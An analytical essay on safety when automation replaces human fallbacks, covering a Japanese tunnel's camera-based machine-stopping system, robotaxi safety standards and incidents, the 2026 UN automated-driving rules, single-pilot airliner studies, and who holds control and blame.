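In the first version, installed in 2019, people and machines carried Bluetooth tags. Okuda, Fujii and Sato explain in *Development of a System to Reduce the Risk of Contact Between People and Heavy Machinery Using ICT* that the measured positions could be wrong by about 10 metres, so Shimizu set the warning line that far outside the danger area. Steel equipment reflected the radio signals and caused frequent false alarms, and engineers had to move the receivers 50 centimetres at a time until the false alarms stopped.

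*Tunnel Safety Management Based on Safety 2.0* (Ueoka, 2022) reports later problems with the tags: everyone had to wear one, batteries needed replacing, and unstable signals caused detection errors. Drivers also had to notice the alarm and stop their machines themselves. Shimizu replaced the tags with cameras and made the alarm automatically stop a wheel loader, an excavator and a rock breaker. A seat sensor also triggers the alarm if a driver gets out.

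The table compares a lookout with a camera system like Shimizu's second version. The last column lists failures that a risk assessment should consider, though Shimizu did not report all of them.

| Function | With a lookout | With cameras | Possible new failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing someone | The lookout watches | Software analyses the images | Dust covers the lens, or the software misses someone crouching |
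| Warning drivers | The lookout gestures or uses a laser pointer | Lights and a siren | A radio link fails, or false alarms teach people to ignore real ones |
| Stopping the machines | Each driver stops one | The system stops all three | A stop signal fails, or drivers look around less because they expect it to work |
| Allowing work to resume | People agree that the area is clear | A supervisor finds and removes the cause, then clears the alarm | The supervisor clears it while someone is outside the camera's view |
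| Noticing other dangers | The lookout may see or hear loose rock | Nobody, unless someone else gets the job | A warning sign goes unnoticed |

The system can stop the machines without human approval, but a person has to release them. That person cannot clear the alarm while the system still detects its cause. This arrangement is sensible in a tunnel, where stopping is usually safe, but a sack that the camera misidentifies as a person can hold up the work until someone moves it.

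The last row of the table is easy to miss because watching for loose rock may never have been in the lookout's job description. Dekker and Woods's objection to substitution applies here, because a camera can do the job the company assigned better than the lookout and still leave undone something else the lookout did.

Removing the lookout also removes a second check. Suppose people enter the area five times a day, a lookout misses one entry in ten and a camera misses one in a hundred. The lookout would miss an entry every two days, and the camera one every 20 days. If both kept watch and their errors were independent, they would both miss the same entry only once in 200 days, but dust could hide someone from both, so the gain would be smaller. On these figures, a company that can afford only one should choose the camera, but it should not call this the safest arrangement.

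### What happened in the tunnel

The system changed people's behaviour. According to Ueoka, it recorded four to six unauthorised entries a day in April and almost none by December. Most of the early entries had a practical reason, such as a machine fault or steel pipes that needed sorting. The rule had simply forbidden these entries, and nobody knew how common they were until the system counted them.

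Shimizu responded by adding remote-control buttons, so that a worker who needed to enter could deliberately set off the alarm, wait for the machines to stop and then go in. This may be the most convincing part of the project, because the company used the information to change a rule that did not fit the work. The workers also contributed to the redesign, and Ueoka considers their involvement an important reason for their better safety awareness.

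But the button makes the fall in alarms harder to interpret. If someone who used to enter without permission now presses the button first, the entry no longer counts as unauthorised. That person is safer, but the number of alarms can fall to zero even if people enter as often as before. It would also fall if the cameras began to miss people. Ueoka's figures have no comparison site and do not include injuries or near misses.

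Earlier results have similar limits. Okuda's journal article on the tunnel (2020) reports that drivers no longer hesitated over whether to stop their machines. In the first system, deliberate alarms fell from 2.6 a shift to 1.9 by the 26th day, although managers had not told workers to reduce them. Okuda and colleagues conclude that productivity fell and then recovered as workers found ways to avoid interruptions. This is plausible, but workers who feel that each stop delays their colleagues may also start taking risks to avoid one.

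Mukaidono himself suggests a good standard for judging such systems. He argues that putting up a no-entry sign does not show that risk has fallen, and that a company should check whether people noticed the sign, understood it and stayed out. Likewise, a company that installs a camera would need to find out how often the camera detects people, how often the machines then stop in time, and whether people come close to moving machines less often than before.

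Tests can answer the first two questions. Japan's infrastructure ministry has organised comparisons of person-detection devices for construction machines under identical conditions. The criteria include the area each device covers when a person is standing or bending, and how well it distinguishes people from objects. Suppliers must also describe the remaining risks. The tests concern people who are standing still when a machine starts or restarts, so a tunnel operator would have to add tests with people walking through dust and noise. Answering the third question requires video from before and after the change. Someone outside the company should review it so that the count includes people the system missed.

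### Four objections

A system that adjusts to people's health and fatigue has to collect data about them. The infrastructure ministry published a request for tunnel-monitoring technology that would record the vital signs and behaviour of everyone underground. Besides safety, the request lists analysing production, measuring efficiency and collecting data for future robots as purposes. A worker could reasonably worry that a device introduced to detect exhaustion will also be used to set the pace of work or to train a robot to replace them. *Introduction of the New Safety Concept "Safety2.0"* (Kojima, Fujii and colleagues, 2020) describes Shimizu's wider project, which also aims to collect all kinds of data from people, machines and the site.

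The promoters reply that collaborative safety improves well-being and lets people work without fear. Okuda and colleagues also held training sessions and asked workers for their views every day for a month. That is better than imposing the system, but it does not limit what the company may do with the data. The second tunnel system suggests a more reliable answer, because its cameras only need to detect that someone is there and so can protect workers without the identity tags of the first version. Adjusting a robot to someone's qualifications or pulse requires personal data, and a company should have to show that the extra safety justifies collecting it.

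Safety 2.0 depends on sensors and networked equipment that can fail, lose their connection or come under attack. Okuda and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms would reduce workers' trust and make it hard to keep using the system. David Brandt of Teradyne Robotics says in Automation World's article that the industry is introducing AI into robot safety cautiously because AI is probabilistic, whereas safety systems have traditionally been deterministic. Attackers may also target safety systems once companies connect them to wider networks, according to the article.

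The promoters' best reply is that the new measures supplement the old ones. IDEC's remote stop works alongside the ordinary emergency switch, and someone must reset the machine by hand before it can restart. A designer can also make the machine stop if a sensor or network fails. This reply is good for a robot arm or a loader, though each needless stop gives people a reason to bypass the system. It is weaker if the company has removed the fence or the lookout because the sensors seemed good enough, since neither is there when the sensors fail.

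If a loader hits someone whom the camera missed, the camera's supplier, the loader's owner, the main contractor and the supervisor who last cleared the alarm may all have contributed. Mukaidono acknowledges that construction projects have several layers of contractors, and that different parties are responsible for reducing risk at different stages. Sharing protection among people, machines and surroundings can make responsibility even less clear, because surroundings cannot be held responsible and each party may assume that another is doing maintenance such as cleaning the camera lens.

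Mukaidono replies by putting more responsibility on managers. He wants them to tell workers when a risk is still too high, recognise that they are relying on workers to prevent harm, and set a deadline for technical improvements. This would correct a common unfairness in which the person with the least power is given the final responsibility for safety. It partly conflicts with his 2018 paper, which says that individuals "bear the ultimate responsibility to deal with risks", although that passage was mainly about careless use of networked devices. Shimizu took a practical step by appointing someone to be responsible for operating its system and writing a manual. Contractors could go further and name who maintains each sensor and who may switch it off.

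Shimizu's own staff reported the tunnel results, and IGSAP, which promotes Safety 2.0, certified the system. Some of the other successes that promoters cite did not involve Safety 2.0. The 2018 paper reports that accidents in which machines caught workers at the glassmaker AGC fell from 40 in 2005 to 10 in 2013, and it credits management commitment and safety measures, including training. Safety 2.0 did not exist until 2015, so AGC's record is better evidence for the older methods.

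Slides by IGSAP (2024) present a certified construction technology that reduces a crew from six people to two. This could prevent injuries because fewer people are near the machine. But it could also leave the remaining two with more to watch, and nobody free to help if one gets hurt. The company should therefore report injuries for the whole job as well as per hour worked.

Serious accidents are too rare for one tunnel to show whether the new system prevents them. Suppose a tunnel site has one contact accident every 20 years of operation, and the system halves that rate. Researchers would need about 940 site-years with the system and 940 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many contractors would have to pool their records, including those for machines other than tunnel loaders. Until they do, near misses are the most practical measure. Contractors could introduce the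 system at different sites on randomly chosen dates so that researchers can compare sites that have it with sites that do not yet.

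## Proposals for safety without a human fallback, and the roles left to people

In the Kumamoto tunnel, the machines still cannot restart until a supervisor finds out why they stopped. A driverless taxi may carry only a sleeping passenger, so the car has to handle a muddy camera or a flooded road by itself. Anyone who removes the driver has to replace all the driver's safety work, including the parts nobody wrote down.

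### The driver's unwritten work

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, divide this work into four kinds:

- Coping with the unforeseen. A driver can tell that a construction worker in yellow is a person directing traffic. A car whose training pictures included too few people in yellow may not.
- Staying within limits. A driver caught in a sudden downpour slows down or waits. A car that cannot drive safely in heavy rain first has to recognise that the rain is too heavy.
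- Fitting in with everyone else. A driver who sees a large building on fire a few streets ahead turns off, and so keeps out of the fire engines' way.
- Respecting law and fairness. A driver is supposed to stop at a stop sign even if the junction looks empty.

Robotaxis have failed at most of these. One tracked the front half of an articulated bus but ignored the back half and drove into that. Others dragged emergency tape and fallen power lines down a street, and one got stuck in wet concrete. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in its way. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had hurt anyone, and Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make all the same mistakes, so the list doesn't show that robotaxis are worse than human drivers. It does show that driving involves much more than avoiding collisions.

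The unforeseen is the hardest of the four to test. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare hazard, and a fleet meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. A ten-million-mile test would reveal only about 950 kinds. If engineers fixed all 950, the fleet would still meet an unfamiliar hazard about every 11,000 miles, compared with every 10,000 before. Many of these hazards will be harmless or manageable by slowing down, but a manufacturer cannot wait to see every kind before releasing its cars.

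### A safety case in place of a driver

UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, requires the manufacturer to argue in writing that the vehicle is acceptably safe without a driver. Koopman originated it, according to the biography in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that nobody will supervise the driving or step in. It doesn't cover drivers' vigilance or their ability to take over, but it does cover maintenance staff, pedestrians, and any outside service that the car's safety depends on.

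The argument takes the form of a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its taxi stays safe when mud covers the front camera. It might support this with four smaller claims:

1. The car notices the mud within a second, as shown by tests with thick, thin and patchy mud.
2. The other sensors see enough for the car to leave traffic, as shown by track tests with the front camera off.
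3. The car will not set off again until someone cleans the lens, as shown by software tests and depot records.
4. Mud rarely covers several sensors at once, as shown by records from cars in service.

A reviewer who discovers that all the service records come from Phoenix in summer has found a gap in the argument, even though the car passed every test.

Much of the standard consists of prompts, which Koopman describes in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* as "all the 'Did you think of that?' things". They include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads on a newly paved black road. The standard states that the prompts are not exhaustive, so it also requires manufacturers to keep measuring safety once the cars are on the road and to use what they learn.

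UL 4600 leaves the manufacturer to define "safe" in its own safety case and sets no maximum crash rate. The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A company that meets it has made a careful argument, but its car may still be unsafe. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, after its contractors and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork instead of using it to look for dangers.

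ULSE, which publishes UL 4600, reports that the trucking company Gatik bases its safety case on the standard, and that a bill in the US Congress would require safety cases for driverless trucks. This is evidence that companies and legislators find safety cases useful, but not that safety cases prevent crashes.

### How a car brings itself to a stop

A driverless car needs a safe state that it can reach without human help. SAE's J3016 calls this the minimal risk condition and defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may have to bring the car to this condition, but at Levels 4 and 5 the car must be able to reach it alone.

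The car first has to detect a problem, such as a failed computer or weather beyond its limits. It then chooses where to stop, gets there with whatever equipment still works, warns other traffic and calls for help. This usually requires backup brakes, steering and power, because the fault that ends the trip must not also prevent the car from stopping. Finally, the car has to stay where it is until a person or system confirms that it can move.

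The best place to stop depends on the fault. Suppose a serious collision follows one in every 5,000 stops in a motorway lane, and the next lay-by is a minute away.

- If the main computer has failed and the backup fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of losing the backup during that minute is one in 60,000. Driving on is about 12 times safer, even if losing the backup always causes a serious crash.
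- If mud has blinded the car and it would crash once in every 100 minutes of driving, stopping in the lane at once is 50 times safer.

A self-driving car that misjudges its situation can do harm by trying to reach safety. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, and it was designed to leave the lane after a side impact.

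Cruise called the crash a freak event, but Koopman and Widen reply that a car that has just struck a pedestrian should never move until it has located that person. Most human drivers would do the same. The rule would have protected the pedestrian even though nobody had foreseen the exact sequence of events.

### Safety as more than a low crash rate

Koopman and Widen argue that the main car standards still define safety as if the car had a driver. In ISO 26262, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk comes from equipment that does not behave as its designers intended. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine because its designers programmed it to stop when unsure has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448, a companion standard, adds dangers that come from incomplete specifications and limited sensors, but it relies on manufacturers finding enough of these before the car goes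 on sale. UL 4600 allows for more uncertainty and counts damage to property and the environment, but its definition of a safety case still covers only "a given application in a given environment". A driver used to keep the car within that environment.

Koopman and Widen propose broader definitions:

| Term | Usual meaning in the car standards | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Injury to people; UL 4600 adds animals, property and the environment | All of these, plus wider costs to society, such as a delayed ambulance |
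| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to those affected |
| Acceptable | Risk is low enough | The system meets every safety constraint, as a safety case shows |
| Safety case | Argument that a system is safe in a given environment | Argument that it meets all its constraints, including when it finds itself outside that environment |

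The most important addition is the safety constraint, a limit that must be met even if crash rates fall elsewhere. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, 18 of them pedestrians, about the American share. With the driverless cars, it has 50 deaths, 36 of them pedestrians, while deaths among everyone else fall from 82 to 14. Average risk has halved, yet people on foot, many of whom never chose to use the cars, are twice as likely to die. A constraint that no group's risk may rise would keep these cars off the road until the manufacturer had fixed the problem.

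Each year of delay would also mean 50 more deaths. Koopman and Widen do not explain how to weigh these lives against the constraint, or who may impose one. If any affected group can, a company may face conflicting constraints. Making risk depend partly on what people consider important also makes it harder to measure. Their proposal is more convincing for constraints that require little sacrifice, such as making way for fire engines, than for those that would keep a life-saving machine out of use.

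Their broader idea of loss has proved useful. In 2024 they asked what robotaxis would do if a power cut disabled traffic lights. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some cars stood waiting for help, which a crash rate would not have recorded.

### The UN rules in 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving in two versions. Countries that apply the first, UN Regulation No. 185, accept one another's approvals. The second is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws, including countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own cars. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but under the United Nations notice, countries can object to Regulation No. 185 until the end of January 2027. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since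 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

The UN rules still judge automated cars against a competent human driver, but no longer require a human fallback in every car. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from a vehicle-security company, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. If a feature needs one, the car must check that this person is ready before handing over. If the person doesn't take over, or the feature has no fallback user, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" seems more accurate than "minimal", since stopping in a motorway lane reduces the risk without minimising it.

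Like UL 4600, the rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's evidence. Companies must show that their simulations are credible, combine them with track and road tests, and fit each car with a recorder that stores safety-relevant data. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly to allow for cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

The rules have gaps. SAE pointed out in an April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the draft required companies to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place. Under that wording, a company would not have to report a car that stopped across a fire station's exit, because the stop would count as a success. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, treats the rules as a beginning and not as proof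 that the technology works. The drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The case for a second pilot

Aviation has been more cautious. Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots on long flights. They also want to explore flights with only one pilot on board. EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres.

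Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a trial could not establish whether flights remain as safe when one of the two pilots is asleep. If a fatal accident happens about once in five million flights, the new arrangement would need roughly 15 million flights without one to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, therefore examined the flight task by task. They described how two pilots handle situations such as an engine failure or a fuel leak, then asked what would change with one pilot asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two experiments in realistic Airbus simulators.

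They found several jobs that the second pilot does mostly by being there:

- Noticing that the other pilot is ill. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average. Cameras and heart monitors were less reliable, especially when the pilot was only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for odd control inputs is of little use in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time.
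- Checking decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying chose an unsuitable airport, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot returned.
- Being awake. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask, and a sleeping pilot would first have to wake up and understand why.
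- Covering for breaks. Healthy pilots go on average a little over two hours between toilet visits, while the rest period in the experiments lasted two and a half.

In the simulator, pilots who had just woken up performed no worse, though only a few took part. But many found it hard to obey a rule that kept them out of decisions for 15 minutes after waking, particularly if they were the captain. In a real emergency, a captain probably won't follow a safety procedure that requires watching in silence.

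Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate safety equivalent to that of two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the same conclusion for single-pilot flights, "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference". The conclusion is about missing proof rather than a measured rise in accidents. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so a new cockpit could change the conclusion.

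The study also does not show that a fully automatic airliner would be less safe, because it assumed that a pilot remained in charge. It is good evidence that the second pilot need not be better than the automation or the first pilot to be hard to replace. Much of the benefit comes from having someone alert in the next seat who makes different mistakes.

### Jobs that do not require the better driver

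If a machine does the driving or flying, people can still do other jobs in the system. Five of these jobs come up repeatedly, and they require quite different abilities.

| Role | Competence it needs | Can the person be less capable than the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and limits | Knowing what the people affected want, and what each limit would cost them | Yes, if something dependable enforces the limits |
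| Approving exceptions | Better judgment or information than the machine has in the cases it refers | Overall, yes; in those cases, no |
| Holding a stop function | Recognising danger in time | Yes, if stopping is safe |
| Auditing afterwards | Time, complete records, independence and the skill to interpret what happened | Yes, if the records reveal the harm |
| Bearing responsibility | Power to change the system, and enough understanding to know when to | Yes |

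A town council can keep driverless taxis off the street outside a school at half past eight without knowing how the cars detect their surroundings. The council needs to understand children, parents and deliveries, and the car's map can enforce the rule. An aim such as "drive considerately" is harder to set, because someone has to turn it into numbers. In the earlier braking example, the designers' penalty for needless stops was enough to make a car keep its speed near a child. Whoever sets such an aim needs help from people who can test how the machine acts on it.

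Approving exceptions is more demanding. Suppose a machine working alone would get 15 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and eight of those errors would be among the 20 least certain cases, which it refers to a clerk. A clerk who gets only five of the 20 wrong reduces the total to 12 errors, even if that clerk would make 60 errors when deciding all 1,000 cases. A clerk who gets ten wrong raises the total to 17. Neither clerk can correct the other seven errors, because the machine decides those cases with high confidence and does not refer them.

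A passenger who cannot drive can still press a stop button when a driverless taxi heads into a flooded underpass. As the gearbox example showed, a person who is usually wrong to stop a machine can still be worth having if needless stops do little harm. But a stop button helps only if the machine is safe once stopped. It is no use in an airliner, and stopping a car on a level crossing could kill everyone inside. Somebody also has to keep watch, which brings back the problem of long, uneventful supervision.

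Auditors can spend a week on a decision that took the machine a tenth of a second, and they often know how it turned out. They may therefore recognise a bad decision even if they could not have made a better one in time. But audits come too late to prevent the first harm, and rare errors are hard to find. If a machine makes one severe error in 2,000 decisions, an auditor who checks 1,000 at random has a 61% chance of finding none, and would need to check about 6,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even a complete record may not help an auditor who cannot understand the work, which is why researchers are working on scalable oversight.

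### Who takes the blame

Of the roles left to people, taking responsibility requires the least skill at the task. A company director can be responsible for a fleet of taxis without being able to drive. The danger is that responsibility falls on someone who had no power over the result.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can protect the reputation of a technology and the companies behind it by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless focused on the operators' mistakes. Elish made a similar argument about the pilots of Air France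 447.

Elish's cases show how an operator can end up taking the blame, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Operators are sometimes at fault, as the safety driver was in the Tempe crash, but it is still striking that prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber. Koopman and Widen note that a car without a driver has no one to serve as a moral crumple zone. Removing the human fallback may therefore have an unexpected benefit, because it leaves the company with fewer people to blame.

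Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what real control would require in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase came from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted more than a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it. The two philosophers set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
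- Tracing: at least one person in its design or use understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The Uber car failed the tracking condition because its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and having a safety driver with a brake pedal did not make up for that. A driverless taxi with nobody inside could meet both conditions if it responds properly to people in the road and someone at the company understands its limits well enough to answer for it. That person need not drive as well as the taxi or follow each of its decisions.

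The theory is better at identifying when human control is only nominal than at confirming that it is real. It does not settle whose reasons count when a passenger wants to arrive quickly and a resident wants a quiet street. Engineers also have no agreed test of how well a system tracks reasons, and a system that tracks them in every trial may still fail in an untested situation. Tracing also gets harder if a machine becomes so capable that no one can predict what it will do.

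Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts part of this into law. It makes an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how each self-driving car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They still have duties such as insuring the car, and they lose this protection once the car has signalled them to take over and given them enough time to do so. For cars that need no such person, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

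Under the Act, a company whose car drives badly can face fines, orders to fix the problem or the loss of its authorisation, rather than simply being guilty in the driver's place. The company commits a crime if it hides safety information or gives false information, and senior managers can be liable as well. Injured people usually claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer. This arrangement is sensible because only the company can correct the software in every car. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, so it has no track record yet.

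### Human authority at a price

Some people want humans to make the final decision even if a machine would decide better. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher worried that public decisions lose legitimacy if they come from systems that citizens can neither understand nor take part in, however good the results are. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly on the ethical ground that a machine should not decide who dies. On views like these, a judge who predicts whether someone will offend again and sends them to prison also owes them reasons, and belongs to a community that can remove judges or change the law.

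The obvious reply is that the harm often falls on someone else. Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year. A machine would get 2% wrong, and officials who make the final decision get 3% wrong. Leaving the decision to officials then causes 1,000 extra mistakes a year, many of which leave people without money they are entitled to. Those people might reasonably prefer the machine.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people cannot provide the oversight they require, and that having people involved makes faulty algorithms look legitimate. A rule like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act could therefore reduce accuracy while adding little human judgment. Green wants public bodies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both to democratic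 review.

People can also keep authority without deciding every case first. Suppose the machine in the benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and wrongly grants another 1,000, and anyone it refuses can appeal to an official. Half of the wrongly refused people appeal, and so do 2,000 people it refused correctly. If officials correct 400 of the 500 wrong refusals and mistakenly grant 100 of the other appeals, total mistakes fall from 2,000 to 1,700. Claimants can be heard by a person who can overrule the machine, and the office makes fewer mistakes than either the machine or the officials would alone.

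Appeals do not help the 500 wrongly refused people who never complain, and they may be the people least able to do so. Appeals also work only if the decision can be reversed. A person killed by a weapon cannot appeal, so the moral case for requiring a human decision beforehand is much stronger for weapons. A pedestrian hit by a car cannot appeal either, but there is little disagreement about what emergency braking should do, and a driver's wish to have the last word is a poor reason to accept more pedestrian deaths.
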